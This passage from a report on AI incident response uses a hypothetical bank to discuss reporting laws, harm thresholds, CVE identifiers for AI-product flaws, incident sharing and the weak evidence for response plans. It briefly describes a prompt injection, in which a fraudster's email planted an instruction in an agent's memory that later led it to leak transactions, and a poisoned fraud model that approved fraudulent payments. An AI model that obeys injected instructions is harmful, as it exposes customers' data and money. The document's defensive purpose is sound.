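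Other EU laws are more likely to affect the bank. The GDPR covers breaches of personal data, DORA covers financial institutions, and NIS2 covers critical infrastructure. Meghnagi and colleagues note that organisations under DORA and NIS2 may already have to report an AI incident if it affects essential services, critical processes or computer systems. The agent's leak of transactions would come under the GDPR. The poisoned fraud model leaked nothing, so the bank's lawyers would have to decide whether it disrupted a critical process enough to require a report under DORA.

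In the US, data breach laws are the state laws most likely to matter to a company that uses AI. All 50 states have one, and CoSAI points out that they can apply when an AI system leaks personal data. They would probably not cover a model that approves fraudulent payments without disclosing any data. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents, but it does not apply to a bank that only uses such a model. Federal rules add duties for health and financial data.

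These laws have different deadlines. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that organisations work out in the first 30 days which laws apply to each AI system, so that nobody has to do so during an incident.

### Attacks whose harm is still unknown

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 requires a report when a system causes harm, not when it is compromised. An attacker may therefore control an agent for weeks without causing a reportable incident. The bank's agent saved the fraudster's note on 3 March and first leaked data because of it on 14 April. If an employee had found the note during those six weeks, a rule based on harm would not have required a report, even though the agent's memory already contained an outsider's instruction.

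Internal thresholds can have the same weakness. Suppose criminals commit 200 frauds a day worth $100 each, cardholders promptly report a tenth of them, and the bank escalates when known losses reach $50,000. Known losses grow by $2,000 a day, so the bank escalates after 25 days, when actual losses have reached $500,000. If someone stole a copy of the model, the bank might never escalate, because it can't easily put a figure on the loss.

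Harm thresholds limit how many reports regulators receive. Agents that read strangers' emails may encounter injected instructions every day, and no regulator could usefully read a report on each attempt. The bank can keep the legal threshold for reporting to regulators and set a lower one for starting its own response: any suspicion that someone has tampered with a model, its training data or an agent's memory, regardless of the known loss. NIST's definition of an incident supports this lower threshold because it includes events that imminently jeopardise a system. The lawyers can then reconsider the reporting duties each time the estimate of harm changes.

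### Vulnerability identifiers and voluntary sharing

A CVE identifier gives a catalogued flaw a unique number, so that suppliers and customers know they mean the same one. Besides EchoLeak, Pustozerova and colleagues mention ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio (CVE-2026-21520), Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307) and a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773). If the bank's inventory lists the products behind its agent, the bank can search for CVE identifiers linked to those products and ask each supplier whether a fix is in place.

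The system suits flaws in products that many organisations use. It would be little help with the bank's poisoned fraud model, which nobody else runs. Other banks could still learn from the criminal's method, but only if the bank shares a description of the incident.

MITRE runs a website for AI incident reports, and CoSAI suggests sending cases to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. MITRE's reporting work covers AI systems in general, and Pustozerova and colleagues want reports on agents to include more, such as memory and delegation. In the US, organisations can also send information to CISA's collaborative. According to Executive Gov, the checklist in CISA's playbook includes a description of the incident or vulnerability, how the organisation detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected.

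CoSAI advises removing personal data before sharing incident information. For the bank's agent, the most useful thing to share would be the wording of the fraudster's email, since OWASP treats malicious prompts as evidence that other security teams can search for. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with fixed categories, which would reveal less about the victim. But categories broad enough to hide a company's identity may omit what made the attack work.

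Companies may stay silent because they fear legal claims or bad publicity. EU aviation rules offer a partial answer. They combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details, and protect people who report from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues take this as evidence that reporting can be compulsory while the people who report are still treated fairly.

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, proposes a centre where AI companies could share security information, like those in finance and energy. It notes that AI changes so quickly that a warning may be useless within months. In the agenda's expert ranking, better sharing of information and incidents came second in importance among all the priorities.

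### Evidence that plans work

There is little evidence that having a plan for AI incidents makes them shorter or less harmful. OWASP's guide came from a panel of experts. Microsoft draws on its own experience but gives no figures comparing incidents handled with and without its methods, and Meghnagi and colleagues report no results from organisations that followed their 90-day programme. The advice is plausible, and much of it comes from long practice with ordinary incidents, but that practice can't show, for example, that a numerical trigger catches poisoned models early.

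A convincing study would need more incidents than researchers have. Suppose a plan halves the time needed to contain an incident, and the natural logarithms of those times have a standard deviation of 1.5, so that a slow incident easily takes four times as long as a typical one. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / (ln 2)² ≈ 74

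incidents in each group, or 148 in total. The database that Grosse and colleagues compiled in 2024 contained 32. Organisations with good plans probably also have better engineers and more money, so even 148 incidents might not show that the plans made the difference.

Exercises are easier to measure. If the bank takes three hours to reach its first containment decision in January and 40 minutes in July, it has probably improved. It should use a different scenario each time, because a group that already knows the answer will be faster.

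The July 2026 agenda describes current practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It proposes exercises on model theft, adversarial inputs and compromised training, along with tools for detecting and investigating such attacks. It also proposes standard playbooks for AI providers, the organisations that use their systems, and regulators. It recommends testing the playbooks in empirical studies and exercises before organisations adopt them widely, and suggests collecting a dataset of real incidents for those tests.

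The experts ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. These rankings reflect the opinions of fourteen workshop participants, who scored the proposals, and seven other experts, who judged how hard each would be to carry out. Some of the agenda's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, and independent reviewers examined the paper with this in mind. The disclosure's examples of possible conflicts include standards, audits and red teaming, but not response playbooks.
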